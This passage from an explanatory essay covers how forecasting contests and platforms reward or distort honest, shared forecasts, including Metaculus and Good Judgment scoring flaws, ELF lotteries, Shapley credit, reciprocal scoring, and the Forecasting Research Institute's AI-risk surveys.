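Sharing the news improves the group forecast but lowers the informed forecaster's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this, because it rewards people only for stating what they believe, not for explaining why. If the organiser paid each person for their own score alone, the informed forecaster would lose nothing by sharing, but wouldn't gain either.

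### Easy questions, copied forecasts and missing comments

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the incentives on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a platform started at Georgetown University. They found that forecasters could often do well by being unhelpful.

Forecasters can improve their average Brier score, where lower is better, by choosing easy questions. Suppose a forecaster averages 0.09 and knows that an event has exactly a 20% chance. Their expected score on that question is 0.16, so they should expect answering it to worsen their average. The same is true of any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, and a forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen their average whatever happens. But a group usually needs the most help with uncertain questions.

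Scoring forecasters against the crowd reduces this problem. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for Good Judgment Open and Foretell, replied that the company's usual scoring system gives zero for a skipped question, so people gain by answering wherever they can improve on the crowd. But they still have little reason to check a forecast the crowd is confident about. Someone who is certain an event won't happen gains only 0.0025 by saying 0% when the crowd says 5%.

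Comparing forecasters with the crowd can also reward copying. As the previous section showed, the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the average member, so a platform that compares people with the average member rewards them for copying the mean. Good Judgment Open avoids this by comparing them with the median score, which on a yes-or-no question is the score of the median forecast. In 2021, one of the two authors, who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within months by entering the crowd's median on every question. Copiers add no information, and if they rarely update, they also slow the crowd's response to news.

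The most direct evidence about sharing is how often the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters left comments. One commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, and the other nine on between 0.7% and 21%. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because they had realised it was better for them not to share. This fits the theory, but forecasters may also comment little because it takes time, and Sempere and Lawsen had no comparison group without rankings.

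Rankings don't always stop people from explaining their forecasts. Foretell later became a programme at RAND that ranked its forecasters, yet its archive records 183,752 written rationales for 200,901 forecasts. The count doesn't show how many rationales contained anything a rival could use. After its first round, a contest on AI progress with a $50,000 prize began requiring at least three comments from each participant, but people can meet a quota like that while keeping their best evidence to themselves.

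Forecasters may even gain by spreading false information. In 2017 an obscure pollster called Delphi Analytica released an apparently fake poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Michigan's sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought the bet cheaply. BenRoesch pointed out that lying is harder on a site that shows everyone's forecasts, because a misleading comment will contradict the liar's own forecast.

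### Gambling for a prize

Competition for rank can also distort the forecasts themselves, as Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 for two forecasters. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event. The first believes it is 80% likely, and the second 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they report 91% instead, they win whenever it does happen, so their estimated chance of winning the prize rises to 80%.

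Sempere and Lawsen simulated a larger contest, with five numerical questions and prizes for the top three. One forecaster knew the exact distribution each answer would be drawn from, and competed against 30 less accurate forecasters. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% chance if winners were picked at random. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%. Misstating the spread of two forecasts by 10 units, when the true spread was around 20, raised it to 17.3%. Distortion lowers a forecaster's expected score but makes the score more variable, which helps because finishing near the top with so few questions usually takes a very lucky score.

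The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

In the simulation, the benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. But a long contest doesn't always make people honest, although organisers often assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, showing that a clear leader can gain by being too cautious. Suppose one contestant knows that each of twelve independent events is 90% likely, and every rival forecasts 50%. Forecasting 90% beats the rivals if more than 70% of the events happen, while forecasting 70% beats them if more than 60% happen. The leader therefore wins about 97.4% of the time by forecasting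 honestly and 99.6% by forecasting 70%.

Adding questions never quite removes the incentive to hedge, but it can make that incentive tiny. With 32 such questions, an honest leader would win more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also showed that two rivals will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about what the other will say. Long contests between people of similar ability are therefore probably fairly safe from dishonest forecasting, but a contest with five questions and one prize is not.

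### When a forecaster who believed 10% should have said 74%

Good Judgment Open and Foretell had a subtler problem that affected even forecasters who only wanted a good score. The platforms averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by the share of the question's lifetime during which that person had an active forecast. If the event happened early, the question closed, and only the days it had been open counted toward its lifetime. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule was not proper.

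In one example, a question is due to stay open for 52 weeks. The event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise it won't happen at all. A forecaster states a probability *x* for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened by then, 0% for the remaining fifty.

If the event happens, the question closes and the forecaster scores (1 − *x*)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks count for only 2/52 of the average and the other fifty add nothing, so the score is (2/52)*x*². The expected score, where lower is better, is

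0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*x*²

This is lowest when 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.0346*x*, which gives *x* = 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, compared with 0.026 for a forecast of 74%. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because a mistake in the first two weeks adds very little to the score if the question then stays open for a year.

The platform can fix this by dividing by the planned 52 weeks in both cases. The expected score then becomes

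(2/52) × [0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9*x*²]

which is lowest at *x* = 10%. The drawback is that people who correctly predict an early event get a surprisingly small reward.

The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, the opening forecast with the best expected score is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01.) Many AI questions are vulnerable because they ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so they can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end.

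Some forecasters noticed the difference in timing. One of Foretell's top 1% commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. They wrote that they would earn many points if the question resolved yes, but that it could only resolve no years later, when they probably wouldn't care about their score.

The flaw also casts some doubt on the evidence for extremizing. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and can happen only in the first half of the period a question is open. Under the faulty rule, the best forecast for that half is 75%. The Good Judgment Project, whose best formula included extremizing, competed in a tournament that used a rule of this kind. Its successor company told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to the sponsor, but that the other participants had voted not to fix it. Sempere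 and Lawsen guessed that the problem had only a small effect on the project's results.

### Which platforms have changed their rules

Metaculus dealt with early closing before Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced a fix. When a question resolves early, the site now gives a score of zero for each day left until the planned closing date and includes those days in the average.

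Its main change since then came in March 2024, when it began dividing prize money by Peer scores, which measure how much better someone's forecasts were than other people's on the same questions. It adds up each person's Peer scores, squares the total if it is positive, and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* replayed past tournaments under several rules. The best forecaster's average share fell from 41% under the old rule to 21% under the new one, while the top ten's share rose from 61% to 73%. Questions with obvious answers no longer earn anyone prize money, because everyone makes the same forecast and gets a Peer score of zero.

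Under the new rule, nobody needs to finish in the top three to win money, so forecasters have much less reason to gamble. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. But the rule still doesn't reward forecasters for sharing what they know. Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so a comment that improves everyone else's forecasts lowers the commenter's own score.

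Good Judgment Open doesn't appear to have fixed its rule. Its scoring rules, last updated in June 2024, still multiply a forecaster's average daily score by their participation rate, and describe no adjustment for questions that close early. Its parent company's private platform for superforecasters was already using a proper rule in 2021. The RAND programme that grew out of Foretell has closed, and its final standings still use scores relative to the crowd.

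### Lotteries that make honesty pay

An organiser with only one prize can still make honesty the best strategy, but only by leaving the winner partly to chance. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without a random element can always give people a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution, ELF, is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance. With *n* contestants, each person's chance of winning is

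1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Contestants can't affect the other people's scores by changing their own forecast, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, and the scoring rule is proper. In the example with honest beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first person sees these chances of winning:

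| | Says 80% | Says 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 20% | 80% |
| ELF lottery | 50.5% | 49.9% |

The lottery removes the reason to exaggerate, but it barely rewards skill. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 has at most a 2% chance. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. But questions about AI are rarely independent, because faster progress would affect most of them at once.

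Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WOMAC* that they knew of no meaningful competition that had used ELF or a later variant, and they thought the randomness was an important reason. To make luck matter less, they proposed scoring people against the best combination of their peers' forecasts, chosen after the outcomes are known. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scores did, but the method is so complicated that they could not fully work out how contestants would try to exploit it.

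Even a lottery that makes honest forecasting the best strategy doesn't encourage people to share evidence. ELF subtracts the other contestants' average score from each contestant's own, so helping the others reduces the helper's chance of winning.

### Paying the whole team

The simplest way to reward sharing is to pay every member according to how accurate the group's forecast is. A member with useful evidence then gains by telling the others. Sempere and Lawsen suggested this for groups whose members the organiser selects in advance, perhaps for their past accuracy.

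A shared bonus can encourage free-riding. Suppose ten people share a bonus equally, and one of them could spend an afternoon finding evidence that would raise it by $200. That person's share of the increase would be $20. If they value the afternoon at $50, they won't do the work, although the team would gain a net $150. The problem gets worse as the team grows, and members who do the work may resent those who don't.

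Joint pay can also lead people to report forecasts they don't believe. Suppose four members of a team say 20% and won't change their minds, while the fifth believes 60%. If the fifth member reports 60%, the team's average is 28%, but reporting 100% raises it to 36%, which that member expects to score better. The exaggeration improves the group forecast if that member is right, but it makes the record of what each person believed inaccurate.

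Sempere and Lawsen also proposed basing each member's reward partly on their own Brier score and partly on the group's improvement over a starting forecast. This gives members some reason to work and some reason to share, but each member is still tempted to exaggerate unless the organiser calculates the group's score without that member's own forecast. The organiser also can't fix the total payout in advance, because it depends on how well people forecast. Dividing a fixed sum according to these scores would make members compete with one another again. Sempere's *Better scoring rules* later proposed a rule called "Beat the house", which is meant to reward collaboration from a fixed budget.

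A group can also pay forecasters directly for sharing evidence. A student contest run by RAND and Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy and separate prizes for comments that identified important factors. Such prizes are easy to organise, but somebody has to judge the comments, and a persuasive comment can still make forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen planned to test a bonus that multiplied a commenter's forecasting score, so a helpful-sounding comment would earn little if its writer forecast poorly.

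### Credit for each person's contribution

An ideal reward would pay each person for how much they improved the group forecast. Each person's share of the improvement is hard to define when one person's evidence is more useful alongside another's. Suppose A knows that a company has finished training a model, and B knows that the company usually releases models soon after training. Over many similar questions, A's evidence alone improves the group's Brier score by 0.05, B's alone by 0.04, and both together by 0.15.

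Paying each person for what they would have achieved alone accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.15. Paying each for what the group would lose without them gives A 0.11 and B 0.10, which adds up to 0.21, more than the total gain. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by averaging each person's added value over every order in which they could have joined:

| | A's credit | B's credit | Total |
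|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B joins first | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

If A and B had instead read the same report, either alone would bring an improvement of 0.05 and the second would add nothing, so each would get 0.025. The rule therefore rewards people for finding evidence that others lack.

Averaging over the orders also removes the advantage of speaking last. If the group rewarded each person for how much the forecast improved when they spoke, A would get 0.05 for going first and 0.11 for going second, so both would wait. This can happen in prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price towards the truth. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that when pieces of evidence are worth more together than apart in a sufficiently strong sense, all traders delay revealing theirs.

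The main difficulty with Shapley credit is finding out what the group would have forecast without someone. Removing A's forecast after a discussion isn't enough, because everyone else has already used A's evidence. Sempere and Lawsen suggested separating the people who gather information from those who forecast, and showing different forecasters different evidence. For A and B, this would take four sets of forecasters, who see neither person's evidence, only A's, only B's, or both. With ten contributors, there are 1,024 combinations. *Crowd IQ* (2024) describes how to approximate Shapley credit by sampling some of the possible orders in which contributors could be added. Running copies of an AI forecaster on the different combinations might make this practical, though the copies may react to evidence differently from the group's members.

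Shapley credit has the same practical problem as the mixed reward. The group needs a baseline forecast, and the total payment depends on the improvement over it. Partly for this reason, *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) bases payments on the accuracy of each seller's own forecasts instead. In its results, one seller had a large weight in the combined forecast but ranked eighth in reward, so accuracy can be a poor guide to how much someone contributes.

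Finally, good evidence sometimes makes a forecast less accurate. If a fact rightly moves the group from 50% to 80% and the event doesn't happen, the person who supplied it gets negative credit. A group should therefore calculate Shapley credit over dozens of questions, and should probably use it to decide whom to thank or invite back rather than to pay people after each question.

### The case for competition

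Competition attracts people and effort, so a group that abolishes it to encourage sharing may lose more than it gains. Witkowski and colleagues note that the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings, would probably have had much less publicity if it had divided the money into small payments. BenRoesch agreed with much of Sempere and Lawsen's criticism but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a far bigger problem than flaws in how the scoring system influenced their choice of questions.

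Rivals also have a reason to find mistakes that friendly colleagues might let pass. People who publish a weak argument often get a correction, which can be worth more to them than the advantage they lost by sharing it. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus and Good Judgment Open had healthy communities that collaborated and frowned on people who pursued accuracy at others' expense. They worried, however, that larger prizes might change this.

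Exaggerated forecasts don't necessarily make the average worse, either. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters are trying to win than when they are honest. Simple averages tend to be too cautious, and exaggeration can partly correct this. But the result depends on a particular model of what people know, and better formulas for combining honest forecasts can make the same correction without exaggeration.

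A large enough group can get many of these benefits by splitting into several small teams that compete. The organiser scores each member's first private forecast to reveal free-riders, then pays each team for its joint forecasts on a few dozen questions. Prize money should rise gradually with a team's score instead of going only to the winner. Members then have good reason to share evidence with their teammates, though not with other teams. The organiser can combine the teams' forecasts and publish all their reasoning once the contest closes.

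## Forecasts that cannot be settled in time

A 70% forecast that AI will pass a test next year can soon be scored, but many important forecasts cover much longer periods. The median expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. No outcome will show whether the experts or the more sceptical superforecasters were closer in time to affect anyone's decisions. Even a prize payable in 2101 would give the wrong incentive, because nobody could collect it after an extinction, so a forecaster who only wanted the money would say 0%. Questions about AI in 2040 will be settled sooner, but governments and companies will have made many of their choices by then, and a reward fourteen years away gives forecasters little incentive to do careful research today.

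Organisers have therefore looked for other ways to score these forecasts. Some use intersubjective resolution, which means comparing forecasters with one another or asking a panel for the answer. Others look for earlier events that ought to change the long-run forecast.

### Predicting the other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the other team to aim for the truth, the best way to match its forecast is to work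 out the truth.

When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, a careless answer can be as stable as a careful one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Nobody gains by being the only one to change, so all three could stay at zero. Karger and colleagues' solution needs one person who always does the careful work. If Bob and Charlie know the group includes such a person, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing the work too.

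In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, Covid cases in India and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person one of three incentives: a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, or a prize awarded by lottery.

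| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prize drawn by lot | −0.34 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

The units are standard deviations from the average error of the people whose prize was drawn by lot. People rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also used people's ranges, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

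This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel that is trying to be accurate. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so people were predicting forecasts that would be rewarded for accuracy. On a question about 2100, the panel's reward would depend on other forecasters instead.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters, spent two weeks predicting how many Americans Covid would kill with and without each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Each person's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

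Nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted, but the forecasts that assumed no new policies could be checked. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed closely on the policies but badly underestimated the epidemic. They may still have ranked the policies correctly, and later research supported some of their rankings, such as the small benefit they expected from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy they had ranked highest. Both teams could read the same published models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

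### When agreement pays better than the truth

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward people for agreeing on a wrong answer. This could happen even with honest, diligent forecasters, like the hundred in the earlier example who each combined a published AGI date of 2035 with private evidence for about 2029 and settled on 2032.

Suppose the organiser pays members for matching the others' median. A member whose own estimate is 2032 expects other people's private evidence to point to about 2032 on average, so they should expect the others to forecast halfway between that and 2035, which is 2033.5. But the others will reason the same way and move later too, so the member should move to about 2034.3, and so on. This stops only when everyone forecasts 2035, the date they all knew before the exercise began, so the forecast contains none of their private evidence.

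Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared opinion. This is unrealistic for AGI because many forecasters have read the same surveys and essays. They also assume that people care about the truth as well as the prize, which helps. If the members in the example gave the two equal weight, they would settle on 2033, and their forecast would still reflect some of their private evidence.

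If an organiser pays forecasters for matching a panel's forecast, their best answer also depends on which panel the organiser chooses. An XPT expert who believed the risk of extinction was 3% should have answered 0.38% if paid for matching the superforecasters. Superforecasters paid for matching the experts should have answered 3%, and neither answer would be evidence about extinction.

Karger and colleagues' main reply is that forecasters with good track records will expect one another to be accurate, and so have little reason to adjust for other people's biases. For private evidence, they recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This probably wouldn't work for an unreleased result inside an AI company, which the whole team could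 miss for the same reason. To discourage laziness and cheating, they suggest having outside judges grade people's reasoning and keeping team membership secret.

Some people will still adjust their answers. After the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. They estimated that these answers differed from their true beliefs by 15% on average.

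A better argument for the method is that the usual alternative is no score at all, and people in the first experiment whose prize was drawn by lot were less accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts of the next one to five years could be enormously valuable if they helped prevent a catastrophe. These are good reasons to use reciprocal scoring to motivate forecasters, but not to treat their agreement as a resolution. An organiser can ask each member separately for their own probability and their prediction of the other team's median, pay them for the accuracy of the second, and publish both. It also helps to add some questions that will resolve within a year, since such questions exposed a large error in the Covid study that the teams' agreement had hidden.

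### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The scoring rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 40% of a group say AGI will arrive before 2040, but the group typically predicted that only 25% would say so. A yes answer scores the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The other 60% answered no, compared with a predicted 75%, so a no answer scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. A separate part of the score rewards people for predicting the percentages well.

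This method favours honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who believes in early AGI knows of at least one believer, so they should expect believers to be somewhat more common than a doubter would. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. In a large group whose members share the same starting assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if the others are honest. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

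However, the method gives an honest but badly informed forecaster no reason to look for better evidence. It also stops being effective once everyone knows what the group thinks. If members have just read that 40% of them expect AGI before 2040, they will predict 40%, and both answers will score about zero. This could easily happen to a panel that publishes its results every month.

Prelec and others later used the same comparison to look for correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes". Those who know it isn't also know that others will make this mistake, so "no" is more common than the group predicted, even if most people answer "yes". This method works when the better-informed people know what the others are missing. In a dispute about AI, each side may think it is better informed and knows what the other is missing.

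### Asking a future panel

A group can also promise that a panel will decide the answer later. This helps with questions that are too vague for a fixed test, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid", but a panel that meets in 2030 won't help a forecaster who needs feedback this year.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this approach for some of the questions it asks its LEAP panel. If there are no good data on the resolution date, the panelists of that time will estimate the answer (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute will probably use an intersubjective method to encourage them to be honest, so they may themselves earn more by agreeing with one another. The panel will also change. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and people who lose interest in AI forecasting may have different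 opinions from those who stay until 2030.

A forecast of a panel's decision also combines a belief about the world with a belief about the panel. The first LEAP report shows how easily readers, and even the people running the survey, can confuse the two.

### What the 23% meant

On 10 November 2025 Murphy and colleagues published results from 339 experts. According to one of the most prominent results, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress, not how likely rapid progress was.

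Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and on 20 November added that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 90%. In December titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, analysed the error in detail and found that the institute had confused three questions:

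- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that the panel will most commonly choose "rapid"?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the last of these questions. The report's main text presented the results as answers to the first, and a footnote described something like the second.

The difference can be large. Take a member who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The member expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will interpret the scenarios differently. The share of votes will then be either 90% or 20%, and the member's best answer depends on the scoring rule:

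| Member's answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | 868 | 24.7 |

Squared error is lowest at the average of the possible outcomes, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Absolute error is lowest at the median outcome, which is 20% because the low share is much more likely. Neither rule makes 23% the best answer.

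LEAP scores this kind of question by squared error, so the member should have answered 36%. If another member had the same expectations of the panel but answered 23%, that member would have thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. The published figure could therefore be far from what the experts believed, and nobody can correct it without knowing what each expert expected of the panel.

The figure would have been right in one special case. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be almost exactly 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought that someone who believed an eruption was 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability. This match requires a unanimous panel and respondents who work out the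 best answer under the scoring rule, and panelists are unlikely to agree so completely about whether AI progress was "rapid".

It's also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The full text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted he had misread it. The institute also asked members of the public, who were probably even less likely to notice the distinction.

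The institute defended the question but not the way it had reported the answers. Murphy and Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, told titotal that they wanted questions they could score even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one expert. If a stubborn panelist will choose "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of his colleagues' votes is still useful, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. Karger thought the criticism did not greatly affect the report's findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main ones.

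These are reasonable arguments for asking about the panel, but the answers don't show what Bob's colleagues believe about AI. One member might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because progress is hard to predict, and another because the panel is no better than a coin toss. titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question, but pointed out that it was one of the few about AI progress in general and the institute had cited it twice in the post announcing the results.

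By 2 December the institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal also proposed replacing the question with a series:

- What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is rapid in your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree? (The survey would ask the same about the other scenarios.)

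The first question would show what experts believe, but nobody could score the answers. The second will have a clear answer in 2030. titotal thought the third could be scored too, but the organiser would first have to ask each respondent whether they thought progress had been rapid.

The institute's later AGI question is closer to the second. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This kind of question works well for the member in the example. Most of the panel will choose "rapid" only if progress is rapid, so the member's probability of a majority for "rapid" is also 23%. If the member thought the majority had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the answer would be 28%, which is still closer to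 23% than 36% is.

The new format can also mislead readers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The widely quoted median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so an expert who gave both answers sees only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of it happening by 2050.

### Early indicators

Another approach is to find events that could happen sooner and should change the long-run forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this for extinction caused by AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the risk by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The result was a "conditional tree", a diagram of how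 the probability changes depending on whether each event happens. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

The questions were ranked by value of information, which depends on how much each answer would change a forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and would raise it to 5.5% if an event with a 10% chance happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would move the forecast by 0.9 percentage points on average. Another event might raise the forecast to 46%, but if it has only a 0.1% chance of happening, learning whether it happens would move the forecast by just 0.09 points on average.

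Eight superforecasters rated some of the new questions alongside the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction. The platforms' users had not chosen their questions for that purpose, but the result shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much its answer would change a long-run forecast.

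Even the best indicators left most of the uncertainty in place. The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments would respond ineffectively. They expected the answer to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, often valued different questions:

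| Question | Uncertainty removed for superforecasters | Uncertainty removed for experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, will AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or other basic activities? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, will developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI at great cost? | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Will there still be no AGI that passes tests of alignment by 2070? | 0.37% | 14.71% |

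Both groups were tiny, so the exact figures don't mean much. But if the differences are real, an indicator could resolve in 2030 and persuade one side while barely changing the other's mind.

Forecasting an indicator correctly doesn't show that someone is right about extinction either, because the link between the two remains untested. In the example, an outcome can show whether 10% was a reasonable forecast for the indicator event, but not whether 5.5% is the right risk of extinction once that event has happened.

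A group can still check whether its members are consistent. Someone who puts extinction at 2%, an indicator at 30%, and extinction given the indicator at 10% has made a mistake, because the last two numbers imply at least a 3% chance of extinction. Many of the forecasters initially made this kind of mistake. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that the institute ask forecasters for new estimates after 2030, to see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted. If a forecaster said that an event would raise their estimate from 1% to 5.5%, and the event happens but their estimate is still 1%, they should explain what else they have learned.

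### When the condition never occurs

Conditional trees rely on forecasts of the form "if A happens, the chance of B is 30%". If A never happens, nobody can score the forecast. A group that makes a hundred such forecasts, each with a 10% likely condition, should expect to score about ten of them.

Forecasters still get the best expected score by answering honestly, because the answer affects the score only if the condition occurs. But when the condition is unlikely, they have less reason to be careful. Being wrong by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score if the condition occurs. If the condition has only a 10% chance of occurring, the expected penalty beforehand is 0.004.

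A second problem arises when people use conditional forecasts to choose policies. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, while believing that masks save lives. The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, but governments are much more likely to impose one after serious accidents:

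| | Serious accidents | No serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |

The overall risk is about 7.4% if there is a pause and 4.1% if there isn't. Both forecasts are correct, but a politician who compared them would conclude that pausing is dangerous.

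Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This makes the question much more useful, but nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy. If the government doesn't adopt it, the forecast of its effects can't be tested directly, and the organiser has to go back to comparing forecasters with one another.

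A conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition never occurs. A forecaster's skill at conditional forecasts can still be checked if enough of their other conditions occur, though skill on likely conditions may not carry over to unlikely ones. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the results come quickly. A group forecasting AI could include many conditions that will probably be met within a year or two, such as the release of a particular model, and use the results on those to decide how much to trust its members' forecasts on less likely conditions.

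Conditional forecasts can also be useful even if they are never scored. As *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes, asking people how various events would change the same long-run forecast shows which events matter to each person's forecast. If two people disagree about extinction but would both give it a 10% chance after a failed attempt to shut down a power-seeking AI, they probably disagree mainly about how likely such a failure is, and they can look for evidence about that.

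## Scoring a group and judging its track record

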